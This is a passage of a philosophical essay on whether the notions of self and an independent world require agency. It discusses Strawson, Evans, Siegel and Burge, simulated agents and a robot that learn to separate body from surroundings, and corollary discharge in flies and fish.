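However, an outside event could be just as good a predictor. The rumble of a lorry might predict the rattling of a window 95% of the time, and the lorry is not part of anyone's self. The commands differ only in that they keep predicting changes wherever the creature goes. From this the creature can infer only a cause that travels with it, which is less than a self who acts but still a large part of that notion.

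Hohwy's account answers the charge of circularity better than Macmurray's or Gapenne's, but it weakens the link between agency and the world. If the brain infers external causes in the same way as internal ones, a creature that only watched could infer external causes too. Acting would be useful for that creature, as for the man in the wheelchair, but not necessary.

### Hearing the same performance again

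The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson started from the notion of an independent world and asked what else a thinker must have in order to have it. In *Individuals* (1959) he imagines a being that has only ever heard sounds, and asks whether it could think of things as existing unperceived. Mandik, in *Objectivity Without Space*, breaks the reasoning into two steps:

1. To think of a thing as existing unperceived, one must be able to make sense of perceiving it, ceasing to perceive it, and then perceiving that very thing again.
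2. To count it as that very thing, and not another just like it, one must think of it as having been somewhere in the meantime.

So the notion of an independent thing requires the notion of space, or of something that does the same job.

Strawson gives his being a substitute for space, a continuous background sound that varies in pitch. Suppose the being hears a performance of a tune at one background pitch. As the pitch rises, the tune fades and another grows louder. When the pitch falls again, the first tune comes back. The being could reasonably think that the first performance had been going on all along at the original background pitch. If it heard the same tune at a third background pitch, it would count that as a different performance.

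Strawson's student Gareth Evans brought the self into this argument. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) he held that someone with the idea of an objective spatial world must be able to think of their perceptions as depending on two things together:

what I perceive = f(where I am, what is there).

This explains how a thing can still exist when one can't perceive it, since one may be in the wrong place. The blind man reasons this way when he fails to find the chair. Rick Grush's *Self, world and space* (2000) adds that one must represent oneself as one object among others in that space.

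Mandik rejects both of Strawson's steps. A flash of lightning could occur with nobody watching, but nobody can see the same flash twice, so a thing can exist unperceived even if nobody could perceive it again. Mandik also replaces the varying pitch with three unrelated background sounds, a washing machine, a saxophone and a crying baby. If the being hears a tune on two occasions with the baby crying in the background, it can count both as the same performance, even though the three backgrounds have no order and so are nothing like a space.

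The lightning seems to me a fair counterexample to the first step as stated, though a defender could say that people understand unseen flashes only because they already believe in a lasting sky where they happen. The crying baby is less convincing. In Strawson's version, the tune fades gradually as the being moves away, which gives the being some explanation for no longer hearing a tune that is still playing. If the washing machine simply replaces the baby, the being has a rule for when to say "the same performance", but no reason to believe that the performance continued.

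None of this requires an agent, because the background pitch could drift up and down by itself and the being would have the same evidence. Evans does connect space with action, holding that hearing and touch locate things in a single egocentric space because there is only one space in which people behave. *The structure of egocentric space* quotes this view and accepts its conclusion, though it suggests that Evans may have reached it too quickly. But his point concerns egocentric notions such as left and right, whereas the space in which the thinker is one object among others is allocentric.

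Glennerster and Stazicker (2017) suggest that the brain could perceive and act in a three-dimensional world without building either kind of map, by comparing its current state with something like a very long look-up table and choosing an output. This is a stronger objection to the claim that perception depends on allocentric maps than to Evans or Grush, who ask what it takes to think of oneself as being in a world.

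The patient RM seemed to offer a direct test because he was aware of the shapes of objects but not of where they were or which way they were turned. The philosopher John Schwenkler concluded that RM saw shapes that did not appear to be in space at all. *Visual Spatial Awareness Probably Requires Visual Awareness of Space* responds that RM could have seen things as being somewhere without seeing where they were.

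### A world that others bump into

Agency plays a larger role in Frith's version of the argument, in which the brain uses an allocentric representation to help predict what a person will sense after each movement. The surroundings feel real because these predictions are almost exactly right. Frith cites virtual reality in support. Its designers have to reproduce what a person would sense after every movement, and they have not fully succeeded, which may be why virtual worlds feel less real than the actual one.

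Frith also argues that allocentric representation is necessary for conscious experience of shape. The evidence comes from a patient known as DF, who has brain damage and can't report the shapes of objects but shapes her hand correctly when she grasps them. She did well when asked which of two dots was nearer to her finger, but badly when asked which was nearer to a cross. This suggests a link between allocentric representation and awareness, but it doesn't show a link with independence, since DF presumably never doubted that the objects she grasped went on existing when she looked away.

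Frith then extends the argument to other people. A boulder that blocks my path will block yours, so if I see you walk round it, I have more evidence that my model is right. People who model the same surroundings accurately will have similar models, and can coordinate without discussing them. People are also better at detecting a faint object when they believe someone else is looking at it too.

This second source of objectivity does not depend on the perceiver's own actions. Frith says that watching rocks roll down a hill can also improve one's model of the hill, and a person can watch rocks without moving. So even if predicting one's own movements exactly contributes to the feeling that the world is real, Frith's account allows some of that feeling to come from watching.

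### The doll that will not go away

Susanna Siegel's argument concerns how things look, and not what a thinker must be able to think. Siegel (2006), in *Subject and Object in the Contents of Visual Experience*, asks how seeing a table or a fish differs from "seeing stars". She imagines looking at a tiny doll, which looks different as you move, as any object would. You come back later, and now nothing you do makes any difference. You shut your eyes or turn away, and you still seem to see the doll in front of you, exactly as before. Eventually, Siegel thinks, you would stop expecting it to behave like an object, and it would seem more like the spots of light people see when they press on their closed eyes. She argues:

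1. The ordinary experience and the late, odd one match in the doll's apparent colour, shape and texture.
2. They still feel different, because only the ordinary one presents the doll as part of the outside world.
3. The best explanation is that the ordinary experience represents two further facts: if you change your perspective on the doll, your experience will change, and the doll will not thereby move.

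So ordinary visual experience presents objects both as independent of the viewer and as perceptually connected to the viewer.

The word "thereby" matters. A dog following at your heels moves because you moved, yet it still looks like a separate creature. Siegel presumably does not mean to exclude the dog, since it moves by its own effort and not just because your viewpoint changed.

Gregory raises a different problem in *Visual Content, Expectations, and the Outside World*. Suppose you sit still and look round your room, and a distant demon would have frozen your visual experience if you had moved. You didn't move, so the demon did nothing. On Siegel's view, your experience was inaccurate because it represented that it would change if you moved, when in fact it would have frozen. But every object was where it seemed to be, and it is hard to believe that the demon's unused plan affected whether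 you saw the room correctly.

Gregory proposes that experience represents something about the present. To see a doll as external is to see it as something that looks different *now* from other places. The odd doll seems to have no bearing on how things look from elsewhere, so it doesn't seem external. Gregory thinks a doll that came closer or moved away each time you moved your eyes would also come to seem like the spots of light, and he explains this in the same way.

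This explains the two experiences about as well as Siegel's proposal does, and the demon case is not a problem for it. It also leaves out the viewer's movements, because other viewpoints are just places. Even on Siegel's account, someone wheeled past the doll changes their perspective on it, and she does not require that they move themselves.

### Objectivity without a self

The philosopher Tyler Burge thinks that most of these arguments require too much. In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) he describes perception as "a sensory capacity for objectified representation", and identifies that capacity with perceptual constancies, the ways perception keeps track of an object's properties as the stimulation changes. A person 1.8 metres tall takes up about 33° of your field of view at 3 metres and about 17° at 6 metres, but does not seem to shrink as they walk away. A sheet of paper keeps looking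 white as the light fades, even to someone who isn't moving.

Burge argues, in Schwarz's summary, that an animal perceives an independent object if the object causes its perceptual state in the right way and the state involves constancies of this sort. The animal doesn't need to know what makes something an object. Burge calls the opposing view, on which the individual must represent the conditions that make objective perception possible, "Individual Representationalism". If Burge is right, an animal can perceive a world of independent things without representing itself as an agent, or representing itself at all.

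Defenders of Strawson and Evans have answered Burge in several ways. Grush (2018), in *Understanding Evans*, replies that Burge misreads Evans, who attributes the intellectual work to the theorist describing a thinker and not to the thinker. Naomi Eilan, in *Perceptual Objectivity and Consciousness*, argues that Burge leaves out what consciousness contributes, because his account applies equally to people with blindsight, who after brain damage can guess correctly about things in a part of the visual field where they report seeing nothing. They cannot say how they know that the property they are guessing about is redness and not another property with the same structure, whereas someone who sees normally can say that it is the property they are looking at.

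Neither reply bears much on agency. Someone could accept Eilan's argument and still think that a conscious observer who never moved would see red. A more relevant reply is that Burge and Strawson are discussing different achievements: perceiving something that is in fact independent, and thinking of it as independent. A bird with good size constancy may do the first without ever considering that its nest exists while it is away. Burge can agree with some of this, since his abstract in *Perception* describes perception as a source of more sophisticated types of objectivity that it does not itself achieve.

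Burge's case refutes the view that people need some notion of themselves to perceive independent things, but not the view that they need one to think of the world as independent. Macmurray held both views. He held the one about perception because he took touch to be the only direct perception of anything other than oneself.

### A subject that never acts

Macmurray says that if he could be totally passive and still conscious, he could not experience resistance. This follows from his definition of resistance, but it is still unclear whether such a subject would also lack the notion of an independent world.

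A woman who had never moved anything, including her eyes, and had spent her life facing a window onto a street would have some reason to believe in things that exist unseen. If cars passed behind a tree and came out on the other side, usually the same colour and at about the same speed, she would predict what she sees better by assuming that each car continues to exist behind the tree. But she would apparently have no reason to keep track of herself. In Evans's terms, where she is never changes, so she can explain every change in what she sees by a change in what is there. Macmurray objects that a subject with only sight could not distinguish perceiving from imagining. But the cars follow regular patterns, so she could learn to tell the two apart if her imaginings came and went without any pattern.

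Evans might reply that she has a self of a sort, because to think that the tree hides the car is to think of the car as hidden from where she is. I suspect this is the closest the arguments come to direct disagreement. If an unstated viewpoint counts as a notion of self, the woman has notions of both self and an independent world without ever having acted. Otherwise, she has only the notion of an independent world. Either way, that notion would not require agency.

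A defender of agency could still question whether a stationary observer would come to believe that cars exist while hidden behind the tree, rather than just learn the rule that a red patch on the left of the tree is soon followed by one on the right. The same doubt applies to an observer who moves, but she has many more views to predict, and so a much stronger reason to replace such rules with a model of lasting objects.

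Gapenne's remarks about living creatures suggest that such a woman is unlikely to exist. Organisms are never completely still, because their muscles tremble slightly and their eyes make tiny movements even when fixed on a point.

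## Simulated agents and robots that learn to tell body from surroundings

Researchers can program a simulated creature with whatever senses and movements they like and see what it learns, which allows experiments that would be impossible with people, such as raising one who has never moved. Many of these simulations start from an idea of the French mathematician Henri Poincaré, who asked in *Science and Hypothesis* (1902) how beings with senses like ours, but no education, would come to locate things in space.

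Suppose a lamp stands in front of you. If someone slides it a step to the left, your view of it changes, but you can restore the old view by taking a step to the left yourself. If someone swaps the white bulb for a red one, no step you take will make the light white again. Poincaré called the first a change of position and the second a change of state. He thought our idea of space comes from changes of position, which we can compensate for by moving.

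He concluded that a being that never moved could not acquire the idea, because it could never correct for a change and so would have no reason to separate the two kinds of change. He thought the same of a being whose movements were involuntary, or that felt nothing when it moved. The first claim is doubtful, because the woman at the window could notice that cars often change place and hardly ever change colour. But she would have to find the difference by watching the cars, whereas a being that moves can test for it.

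### Counting the dimensions of space

Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003), in *Is There Something Out There?*, turned Poincaré's idea into a calculation. They considered a brain connected to a body it knows nothing about, and suggested that the notions of body, environment, space and object might all result from the brain's effort to explain, with as few variables as possible, how its inputs depend on its outputs. To support this, they showed that a simulated organism could work out how many dimensions its space has.

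An invented creature shows the principle. It lives on a rail with a lamp, and its sensory input consists of three numbers: where the lamp's image falls on its eye, how bright the image is, and what colour it is. The creature can slide along the rail or widen its pupil, and the lamp can slide along the rail or change colour. If distance has no effect on brightness, the input can vary in two independent ways when only the creature moves (place and brightness), two when only the lamp changes (place and colour), and three when both change. Since 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, there is one kind of change that both the creature and the lamp can produce, which is sliding, so the creature's space is one-dimensional.

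In general, let S be the sensory input, M the state of the body as set by its motor commands, and E the state of the surroundings. The input depends on both, so S = φ(M, E), where the rule φ depends on the creature's body and on physics. For small changes,

dS = (∂φ/∂M) dM + (∂φ/∂E) dE.

The first term is the change in input due to the body, and the second is the change due to the surroundings. Laflaquière, Argentieri and colleagues (2018), in *A Non-linear Approach to Space Dimension Perception by a Naive Agent*, set out the rest of the calculation, which they credit to Philipona. It uses four numbers:

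- m is the number of independent ways the input can vary when only the body moves (dE = 0).
- e is the number when only the surroundings move (dM = 0).
- b is the number when both move.
- d is the number of ways that the body and the surroundings can each produce, which are the compensable changes.

Adding m and e counts the shared changes twice, so b = m + e − d, and therefore

d = m + e − b.

The creature can estimate m, e and b just by recording its input many times under each condition.

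In *Perception of the structure of the physical world*, Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues applied the method to a virtual rat's head with two eyes, two ears and eight whiskers. These produced 90 signals, which the researchers scrambled into 300 inputs. The program's 300 outputs fed in scrambled form into sixteen controls. Six of these set the position and orientation of the head. Each eye had five more, three for its direction, one for the width of the pupil and one for the opening of the eyelids. The surroundings consisted of nine lights that could move in any direction.

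With the lights still, the program found that the input could vary in 14 ways. This is two fewer than the number of controls because closing an eyelid has the same effect as narrowing the pupil: less light gets in. With the head still, there were 27 ways, three for each light. With the two sets of changes combined, there were 35. So

d = 14 + 27 − 35 = 6,

which is correct, because a rigid object in ordinary space can shift in three directions and turn about three axes. The program could also find the motor commands that produced these six movements, and they moved the head as a rigid whole. Each was an arbitrary mixture of shifts and turns, which the program could not yet separate.

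The same three measurements are also enough to divide the changes in input, at least roughly, into those that only the body can make, those that only the surroundings can make, and those that both can make because they share a space. Of the 14 ways in which the body can change the input, 6 are shared. The other 8 correspond to turning each eye separately (three ways each) and changing the amount of light each eye lets in, and no movement of the lights can imitate them. Of the 27 ways in which the lights can change the input, the 21 that are not shared correspond to rearranging the lights relative to one another, and no movement of the head can undo those.

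The method is delicate in practice. Laflaquière and colleagues simulated a head with two eyes that could turn in nine ways, facing three lights that could move in six. Moving both together gave 12, so d = 9 + 6 − 12 = 3, for the three ways of turning the head. The standard way of estimating these numbers worked well when movements were no larger than a millionth of a degree. It became steadily less reliable as they grew, because the formula treats φ as a straight line and φ curves over larger movements. A technique designed for curved data did even worse at first, never getting m or b right, apparently because the recorded inputs varied far more in some directions than in others. To fix this, the researchers had the agent change how it moved to explore more evenly.

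### What the count takes for granted

Exchanging m and e in the formula leaves d unchanged, so the calculation gives the right number of dimensions whichever set of changes came from the body. It does not reveal which changes are the creature's own. The creature needs that information at the start to sort its recordings into the right conditions, and it can get some of it by noting when it is sending commands.

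That lets it detect when its body is still, but not when its surroundings are. For the virtual rat, the researchers kept the lights still. *Acquisition of a space representation by a naive agent* (Le Clec'H, Gas and O'Regan, 2016) proposes a way for a creature to check through its own actions whether its surroundings are still. It takes a step, then exactly the opposite step. If its input is back to what it was, the creature assumes that nothing else moved, and if not, it discards the recording. The test can be wrong if something moves and then moves back, and it relies on the creature being able to reverse its step exactly.

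The count can also treat a non-spatial change as spatial. Suppose the lamp on the rail can dim as well as slide and change colour. Then e = 3 and b = 3, so d = 2 + 3 − 3 = 2, and the creature would conclude that it lives in two dimensions, one of which is brightness. Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues (2018) say in *Discovering space* that the surroundings cannot produce a change equivalent to an agent changing a sensor's sensitivity. This is usually true, but a cloud passing over the sun dims a whole scene much as a narrowing pupil does. Poincaré could exclude the pupil because people do not move it voluntarily and do not feel it move. This is the first sign in these models that it might matter whether the creature itself is acting.

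The agent can also err in the other direction. The simulated arm in *Discovering space* carries an eye that can both shift and turn, but the object it looks at only shifts. The researchers chose this deliberately, and as a result the agent does not count turning its eye as a movement in space. A creature using this method therefore learns which changes its own body can undo in its own surroundings, and these may be more or fewer than the changes a physicist would call spatial.

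### An agent that finds distance by matching

A creature cannot tell how far something has moved just by counting dimensions. *Learning abstract perceptual notions* (Terekhov and O'Regan, 2019) describes a very simple agent that can learn to do so. Its body is a tray in which a muscle pulls a light sensor from side to side. The agent receives two signals, the brightness at the sensor and a proprioceptive reading that depends on the muscle's length. The proprioceptive reading changes unevenly with the sensor's position, and the agent has no other information about where the sensor is.

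As an invented example of how the agent learns, suppose its sensor stops at five evenly spaced places where the muscle readings are 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16. The agent scans once, something shifts its surroundings by one place, and the agent scans again.

| Muscle reading | Brightness before | Brightness after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 |
| 9 | 5 | 2 |
| 16 | 2 | 8 |

The agent looks for the same brightness in both scans. Brightness 3 was at reading 1 and is now at reading 0, brightness 9 has gone from 4 to 1, brightness 5 from 9 to 4, and brightness 2 from 16 to 9. The agent records these pairs as a rule:

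1 → 0, 4 → 1, 9 → 4, 16 → 9.

If the agent is in a different place, where the five brightnesses are 4, 6, 1, 8 and 3, and the surroundings shift by the same amount, the brightnesses become 6, 1, 8, 3 and 5. None of the numbers in these two scans are in the same places as before, but matching them gives the same rule. So the rule describes the shift regardless of what shifted. Terekhov and O'Regan call rules like this "sensible rigid displacements", meaning displacements as they exist in the agent's own signals.

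The rule also corrects the uneven readings. One rule covers both the jump from 16 to 9 and the jump from 1 to 0, so they must be the same distance, even though the first looks larger. In the actual simulation, the agent had two sensors a fixed distance apart, to make false matches less likely, and five lights around it. The researchers displaced the agent 191 times and calculated the distance between muscle readings from the rules that linked them. The corrected readings rose almost in a straight line with the sensor's true position, which the agent never had access to.

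Terekhov and O'Regan call their algorithm ad hoc, and Le Clec'H and colleagues identify one step where it gets outside help. To build up a rule, the agent has to collect matches that all belong to the same displacement, but it cannot work out from its own signals which displacement has occurred. Le Clec'H and colleagues avoid the problem by giving their agent a foot as well as a movable eye. The agent steps to one side, then finds the eye movement that restores the original view. Because it caused the displacement, it can label the matches with the foot movement, and later use the resulting rules to recognise displacements it did not cause. A passive agent would need another way to label the matches.

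*Space as an Invention of Active Agents* (2016), which describes a two-dimensional version of the agent, makes the most direct claim about action. It holds that an agent's own actions are crucial for acquiring the notion of space, although an agent that already knew there was space might reconstruct it without acting. The simulation is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the agent's data are pairs of readings, one from the muscle and one from the light sensor, and do not include motor commands. If someone else pushed the sensor back and forth in its tray, the pairs and the rules would be the same. The sensor has to move and the agent has to receive a signal of the sensor's position, but the agent does not have to move it. The simulated arm in *Discovering space* cannot settle the matter either, because that simulation leaves out proprioception on the assumption that it merely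 duplicates the motor commands.

The two-dimensional agent could tell changes in its surroundings from the effects of its own movement, an ability that the notion of a stable world requires. It jumped to a new position while a circle of lights in front of it stretched or shrank by a random amount, and it had to judge whether the surroundings had changed or whether its jump explained everything. It looked for a rule that would turn the old view into the new one, and if no rule fitted, it concluded that something had changed shape. The researchers set its threshold so that it correctly reported no change nine times out of ten when the circle's size had changed by less than half a percent.

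*Space as an Invention of Active Agents* also describes an agent whose world consists only of sounds, and which forms the same kind of rules for shifts in pitch that the other agents form for shifts in space. Strawson imagined a similar being, for whom the pitch of a background sound took the place of position, and the agent's method is one by which that being could learn its substitute for space. The paper concludes that there may be no physical space at all. But the example shows only that an agent could form these rules without being in a space, and it would be surprising if so many of our own rules fitted together so well by accident.

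### A robot lying on its back

*Scaffolded acquisition of a robot self–world distinction in a layered architecture model* (Manneschi, Jimenez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to have a robot learn which parts of what it sees are its own body. The simulated humanoid robot lay on its back, looking up through a single camera in its head. A ring of coloured boxes turned in front of it against a black background, like the mobile over a baby's cot. The robot moved its hands to one randomly chosen position after another, imitating the way young infants wave their arms.

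The first layer of the system received the camera image, with an estimate of how each part of it was moving, and the positions and speeds of the robot's 23 joints. It did not receive the motor commands. It compressed this information into two short lists of numbers, a "self" code and a "world" code. The program used both codes to redraw the image, and a mask determined how much each contributed at each point:

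image = mask × picture from self code + (1 − mask) × picture from world code.

If the mask was 0.9 at some point, 90% of what appeared there came from the self code.

The program learned to separate the arms from the boxes because it also had to recover the joint signals from the self code. Nothing in the image marked the arms as belonging to the robot. In addition, the program varied at random how much the self code drew on the camera and how much on the joints. The positions of the joints determine where the arms appear in the image but do not show how far the mobile has turned. A self code based on the joints can therefore be used to draw the arms but not the boxes, which are left to the world code.

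For the first 10,000 rounds of training, the researchers switched the world code off, so the program had only the self code to work with. It learned a rough outline of the body. They then switched the world code on and trained both codes until round 100,000. The self code became much better at picking out the body, and the world code became much better at picking out the mobile. The researchers scored the results against the simulator's record of which points in the image belonged to the robot, a record the program had not used in learning.

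The trained system separated body from surroundings about as well with the joint signals alone as with both the joint signals and the camera, and slightly worse with the camera alone. The only body part it handled badly was the torso, which hardly moved during the arm movements. Some of the torso ended up in the world code.

Only the second layer used commands. It learned how the self code would change over time, given the current self code and the hand movement that the robot was about to make:

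dz/dt = h(z, a),

where z is the self code, a is the intended change in hand position, and h is a function the layer learns. The researchers trained it after they had finished with the first layer and fixed it in place. From a starting point and a series of intended movements, the second layer could then predict the robot's joint signals and what its body would look like. Its predictions of the joints were fairly accurate for about 20 steps and then tended to underestimate the movement. Even 100 steps ahead, it got close to 90% of the points in the picture of the body right.

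Manneschi and colleagues then changed the design in five ways to see what mattered.

| Version | Separating body from surroundings | Predicting the robot's own future |
|---|---|---|
| No first stage for the self code | Failed, because the world code drew nearly everything | Still able to predict joint signals |
| Both layers trained together throughout | Worse when only the camera was available | About as good |
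| Errors in prediction used to adjust both layers | Better | Better |
| No joint signals as input | Poor | Poor |
| No joint signals as input, errors used to adjust both layers | Poor | Surprisingly good for joint signals |

The third version was the most accurate, but the original design needed about 98% fewer basic arithmetic operations. Manneschi and colleagues think this suggests why it might help a developing brain, which uses a lot of energy, to learn a simple division between body and surroundings first and build on it.

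### What the robot learned without commands

The robot first separated its body from its surroundings by correlating vision with proprioception, without using motor commands. Its arms had to move, but the first layer would have learned the same thing if engineers had moved them while keeping their own hands out of the camera's view, because the joint signals and the image would have been related in the same way.

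This is awkward for the thesis that the notions of self and world both come from acting, because here the distinction comes before any use of commands. It is less awkward for a thesis about the self *as agent*. Manneschi and colleagues connect the first layer with the sense of ownership and treat the second as a possible basis for the sense of agency, since it predicts the results of commands. On this picture, a creature learns what its body is before it learns what it can do with that body.

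Without proprioception, the system no longer separated body from surroundings well. This was true even of the last version in the table, whose second layer still received the intended movements and could reshape the first layer through its errors. Information about commands therefore did not make up for the missing proprioception, which supports Gapenne's view that proprioception has a special role.

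But the design may have made this result likely. Without joint signals, the self code can simply compress the whole picture, including the boxes. A fairer test would give the first layer the commands instead of the joint signals. The robot's arms go more or less where the commands send them, so the commands would carry much the same information about their position, and the first layer might do nearly as well. If it did, the two signals would be interchangeable for this purpose, as long as nothing obstructed the arms.

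The "world" in this model is also very limited, consisting only of whatever in the picture the robot's joints do not account for. The robot has no neck joints, so it never has to distinguish a moving scene from a moving head, and the mobile is always in front of it. The researchers left the world code out of the second layer because the mobile turns regardless of what the robot does. So the robot has something like a division between its body and what lies outside it, but nothing that would count as representing its surroundings as stable or as existing when it does not perceive them.

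The robot's learning order is also not evidence about which notion comes first, because the researchers imposed it. When they left out the first stage, the world code came to represent the whole scene, because reconstructing an image from the image itself is easier than learning how it relates to the joints. The result does show that a system can represent its surroundings in detail without separating itself from them. The self code could still predict the joint signals, so the system had some of what it needed for each notion but did not separate the two.

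### When prediction fails

Manneschi and colleagues also describe earlier robotics work that relates the self to prediction in a different way. In 1998 Jun Tani built a mobile robot that navigated by vision, with one network controlling it and another learning to predict the sequence of things it would perceive. Tani suggested that a form of self appears when the predictions diverge from the first network's output. In a 2022 paper, he and Jeffrey White revised this view. They proposed that the robot already has an implicit self while its predictions are correct, and that the difference between self and world becomes conscious when the predictions fail and the robot needs effort to get back on track.

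Something like this happens to the blind man who reaches for a missing chair, because only then does he ask whether he made a mistake or the room has changed. But he can ask only because his model already represents himself and the room separately. A robot with a single network that predicts its next perception could detect the same failure but couldn't attribute it to itself or its surroundings. Tani's proposal explains when someone becomes aware of the distinction between self and surroundings better than it explains how the distinction arises.

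Bechtle and colleagues trained a humanoid robot to predict what its own movements would look like and used the predictions to weaken the parts of the image that its body produced. They argued that this could help a robot learn that objects persist while hidden, presumably because its own arm often hides them. Few other proposals in this literature connect a model of one's own movements to the independence of objects. Learning that objects persist would still depend mostly on whatever keeps track of the object behind the arm.

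Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions, have a more exact way of isolating an agent's own effects. They compare what follows an action with what would have followed if the agent had done nothing:

effect of the action = next state after acting − next state after doing nothing.

Suppose a robot pushes a cup along a table while a mobile turns above it. The mobile turns by the same amount whether or not the robot acts, so subtracting the movement that would have happened without the action leaves the movements of the arm and the cup. The robot cannot both act and keep still at the same moment, so it has to estimate what would have happened without the action from similar situations in which it kept still.

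The first layer of Manneschi and colleagues' robot would instead leave the cup in the surroundings, because the joints determine where the cup is only while the hand is touching it. The comparison with doing nothing groups the cup's movement with the arm's. The robot's layer therefore identifies what belongs to the body (ownership), while the comparison identifies what the agent has brought about (agency) and, unlike the layer, requires a record of what the agent did.

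### What the programmers supplied

All these models begin with a distinction between input and output. Even if the simulated brain has no information about what its signals mean, it receives one set and sends another. Manneschi and colleagues built in much more, including two separate codes, the rule that joint signals belong to the self, and the order of training. Their robot learned which parts of the image belonged to the self and which to the world, but the division between self and world was already part of its design.

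A defender of the thesis could accept this. Evolution may have supplied animals with a similar division, and *Discovering space* grants that brains probably come with some built-in processing. The thesis would then be that an animal is born able to make the distinction but has to act, or at least move, to find out where the boundary lies. This is weaker than saying that the notions are constructed from nothing, and the robot results support it quite well.

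The models give the agent no reason to draw the boundary between body and surroundings. The robot on its back waves its arms at random and gains nothing by telling its hand from a box. An animal, by contrast, can be harmed if it mistakes its own leg for food or fails to notice that something else has started to move its leg. The models also have no lasting self in the ordinary sense. The agent in the tray has muscle readings and has to store its last scan to compare it with the next, but it does not remember that scan as its own.

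### Output, input and present-day AI

Pezzulo and colleagues (2026) argue that animals ground their world models in what they do with their bodies, that current AI lacks this grounding, and that future embodied AI will need it.

During its initial training, a language model predicts text that people have written. Its outputs don't affect what it receives next, so all its input is what von Holst and Mittelstaedt called exafference. When it later writes a reply, each word it produces becomes part of its input for producing the next. This input is reafference, but the model can't learn anything about a world from it, because it exactly copies the output. In this respect, the model resembles the creature Gapenne considered, whose only sense is proprioception and whose own actions determine every change it senses.

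When such a model runs a command on a computer, by contrast, the result depends partly on the command and partly on what is on the computer. O'Regan thought an experience must depend on both the agent and the world in this way for it to seem to be of a real world. To predict the result well, the model has to take account of files it has not looked at, and of which changes to them it made itself. It does not need a body to do this. Producing the right command does not show that a system keeps track of its own changes separately from everyone else's, and systems may differ in whether they do.

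Some researchers think that whether an AI system can tell its body from its surroundings bears on whether it could be conscious. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Butlin, Long and colleagues drew 14 "indicator properties" from scientific theories of consciousness, taking as a working hypothesis that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness. A system has one of these properties, embodiment, if it models how its outputs affect its inputs and uses this model in perception or control. A simulated body would be enough. They treated systems with more of the indicators as better candidates for consciousness, and judged that none of the AI systems they examined was a strong candidate. Butlin, Long and a larger group defended the same general method in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025).

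Manneschi and colleagues' robot satisfies only half of the embodiment indicator. Its second layer models how intended movements will change what it senses, but the robot does not use these predictions to decide how to move. An ordinary controller drives its arms to random targets. Manneschi and colleagues plan to have the robot use the model to reach for things. The virtual rat may come closer, since its program learns how its outputs affect its inputs and can then use this to move its head as a rigid whole. If that satisfies the indicator, a simulation from the early 2000s with 90 sensors had one of the 14 properties, and few people would think it much more likely to be conscious for that reason.

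## Corollary discharge in animals and the stability of the seen world

The physiologists who proposed corollary discharge in 1950 could not directly observe whether an animal used its own motor commands, so they inferred it from the way a fly walked and a fish swam.

### A fly with its head upside down

Von Holst and Mittelstaedt (1950), in *Das Reafferenzprinzip*, discussed a drone fly walking inside a cylinder with vertical black and white stripes. When the cylinder turned, the fly turned with it. This reflex, the optomotor response, helps a fly keep its course. If something swings the fly to the left, its view slides to the right, and the fly turns back by following the view.

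When the cylinder was still, the fly turned freely. But a voluntary left turn also makes the view slide to the right, so the reflex should turn the fly back every time and prevent it from ever changing direction.

Von Holst and Mittelstaedt tested whether the fly is blind during its own turns by twisting its head through 180° about the long axis of its body, which reversed the sideways motion of the image. This would have made no difference to a fly that was blind while turning, but once the fly began to turn in either direction, it kept circling.

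They concluded that the fly expects a particular image motion from each turn, and that an efference copy cancels this motion. If the fly turns right at 50° per second, and motion to the right is positive, the image normally slides at −50. The copy contributes +50, so the sum is 0 and the reflex has nothing to follow. With the head upside down, the image slides at +50 and the copy still contributes +50. The sum is +100, as if the surroundings were moving to the right, so the fly turns further right to follow them.

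The American neuropsychologist Roger Sperry reached a similar view independently in the same year. Fukutomi and Carlson (2020) recount in *A History of Corollary Discharge* that he turned one eye of a swellfish by 180° and covered the other with foil, and the fish also moved in circles. Removing its balance organs, forebrain or cerebellum did not stop the circling. Removing the part of the optic tectum (the main visual area of a fish's brain) that received signals from the turned eye did. Sperry inferred that visual signals meet signals about the fish's own movements there, and he called the movement signals corollary discharge. But removing that area also blinded the turned eye, so any theory that attributes the circling to what the fish saw would also predict that it would stop.

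The fly's behaviour does not prove the existence of a copy either. Heisenberg and Wolf (1979), in *On the Fine Structure of Yaw Torque in Visual Flight Orientation*, credit Mittelstaedt himself with seeing this in 1951. The fly might just add its own urge to turn to a reflex that never switches off. As an illustration, let the urge be d, let the fly's actual turning speed be w, and let the reflex be nine times as strong as the slide of the image. The reflex opposes a voluntary turn, so

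w = d − 9w, and therefore w = d/10.

A fly with an urge to turn at 500° per second would turn at 50° per second. As long as its urges were strong enough, it could turn at will without a copy of the motor command. With its head upside down, the reflex would add to the turn instead of opposing it. Every turn would trigger a reflex nine times as strong in the same direction, and the fly would speed up until it could turn no faster.

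Choosing between the two accounts requires changing what the fly sees during a turn. Heisenberg and Wolf glued fruit flies to an instrument that measured how hard they tried to turn, and used a motor to move the scenery around them. Flying fruit flies turn in abrupt jerks. If the scenery moved during a jerk as the turn itself would have moved it, the fly did not respond, but if it moved the other way, the fly made a fast, vigorous turn. A reflex that never changes should have responded to both, so something linked to the jerk must alter how the fly responds to what it sees. It need not subtract an exact amount, since a filter that blocked motion in one direction would have the same effect. Jékely and colleagues cite later recordings showing that visual cells in the fly's brain receive a signal that suppresses their response to voluntary turns.

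### The subtraction in degrees per second

The sums for the fly and for the turning eye are both cases of the same subtraction:

exafference = total input − predicted reafference.

Suppose you sit on a swivel chair that a friend is turning to the right at 20° per second, and you turn your head to the right at 60° per second relative to your body. The balance organs in your inner ear detect that your head is turning at 80° per second in space. Your brain predicts 60° per second from the command to your neck, and the remaining 20° per second comes from the chair.

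The brain has to predict the result of the command, not merely copy the command. If a heavy helmet slows your head turn from 60° to 50° per second while your chair turns at 20° per second in the same direction, your head's total speed is 70° per second. A brain that still predicts 60 will conclude that the chair is turning at 10, half its true speed.

Jékely and colleagues give the natural example of fish, which sense the flow of water along their bodies and stimulate this sense by swimming. After a burst of swimming, a fish glides for a while with its muscles still, and water keeps flowing past it. In zebrafish, the corollary discharge can last into the glide, after the motor commands have stopped. Larvae of some sea animals are so small that the water's viscosity stops them almost at once, so the same command has a different result.

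### One neuron in a singing cricket

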